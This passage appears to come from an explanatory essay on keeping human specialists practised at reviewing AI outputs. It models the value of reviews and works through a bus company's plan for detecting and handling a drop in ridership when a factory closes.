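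At first, each AI is wrong 40% of the time, and a specialist corrects 40% of the errors in reviewed work. Correcting an error completes a case only if the other two stages are right, so a review adds an average of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.058 completed cases. Because a review costs the equivalent of 0.083 completed cases, the first one loses money initially and is worthwhile only because of what the specialist and the AI learn from it.

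Over 30 periods, the best schedule fixed in advance produced the equivalent of 26.6 completed cases after costs. A policy that responded to what each specialist and AI had learned produced 29.2. A simple rule did almost exactly as well. It sends the reviewer to the stage with the least accurate AI, breaks ties by choosing the more skilled specialist, and stops the reviews once every AI has reached its best level.

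Stopping reviews makes sense in this model because nobody forgets and nothing outside changes. Bainbridge gives reason to think that stopping could do harm otherwise, and Heydari's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much. When every AI is wrong only 10% of the time and the specialists correct 90% of errors, a review is worth 0.073 completed cases, about 0.010 less than is given up to do it. If a specialist who stopped reviewing fell back to correcting 40% of errors, and a novel change then raised that AI's error rate to 40% again, a review would be worth 0.13 completed cases, compared with 0.29 for a practised specialist. That difference of 0.16 from one review after the change would offset the net loss from about 15 practice reviews before it.

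### A worked allocation for the bus company

The bus company can now assign each step. This example uses the same invented figures as before: 1,000 passengers on a normal weekday, including 100 factory workers, and a standard deviation of 100.

| Step | Who acts | What triggers the next handover |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A control chart follows the counts, a language model reads local news, and drivers report what they hear | The chart reaches 5, or a report names a major employer, school or road on the line |
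| Interpret | The planner, with a list of prepared scenarios | The planner confirms a cause with someone who would know |
| Respond | The planner adjusts the forecast, and the operations manager decides on any timetable cut | Counts for 20 working days after the change are available |
| Update | A data engineer adds the missing input and retrains the model | The new model is ready to run beside the old one |
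| Check | Software scores both forecasts, and the planner reviews the result | The new model takes over if it does at least as well for 20 working days; otherwise the planner investigates again |

The company needs warnings from its charts as well as from drivers and the newspaper. Each chart uses a frozen copy of the forecast so that automatic updates can't hide the change. If charts on 40 lines were set to detect only falls, together they would give about one false alarm a month, and each would still take about ten working days to detect a closure like this one. Drivers and the newspaper could give earlier notice, but would also pass on many irrelevant stories.

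Suppose a driver hears that the factory will close at the end of the month. The planner phones the factory, confirms this, and learns that 400 people work there. An earlier count at the factory stop suggests that a quarter of them come by bus, so the planner lowers the forecast by 100 passengers, starting on the closing date. The planner keeps the timetable the same for now, because running a few half-empty buses does less harm than leaving passengers behind.

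If the chart's alarm had gone off first, the planner would start by checking whether the fall was concentrated at the factory stop, which would suggest a cause at the factory, or on one vehicle, which would suggest a problem with its ticket reader. If alarms go off for several lines on the same day, the planner looks for a common cause before investigating each line. When no planner is available, the normal timetable runs and the alarm goes to the operations manager.

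The adjustment expires after ten working days unless the planner renews it. By then, the average count has a standard error of 100/√10, or about 32 passengers. The planner renews the adjustment if the average is below 950, halfway between the old level and the expected new one. This rule has about a 6% chance of ending a correct adjustment, and the same chance of keeping one based on a false rumour. The planner can correct either mistake at the 20-day review.

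After 20 working days, the standard error has fallen to about 22 passengers, small enough to estimate the factory's effect reasonably well. The engineer adds an input for whether the factory is open and keeps the older data, which still show how rain and school holidays affect the other passengers. The planner's adjustment must end on the day the new model takes over. Otherwise both will subtract the factory workers, and the forecast will be about 800 when 900 people ride. The frozen copy behind the chart also needs replacing that day, or the chart will keep signaling a change the company has already dealt with.

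Between alarms, the planner spends one morning a week making a forecast before seeing the software's. This takes little time and provides some of the practice that Bainbridge recommends. The forecasts also give the company a record of what the planner knows that is missing from the model, and the company can examine this record with the test that Alur and colleagues devised. Twice a year, the operations manager gives the planner the counts from an old disruption, without the dates or the cause, and asks what happened and what to do. Some of these exercises should use counts from a period with no disruption, so that the planner also practises leaving the forecast alone.
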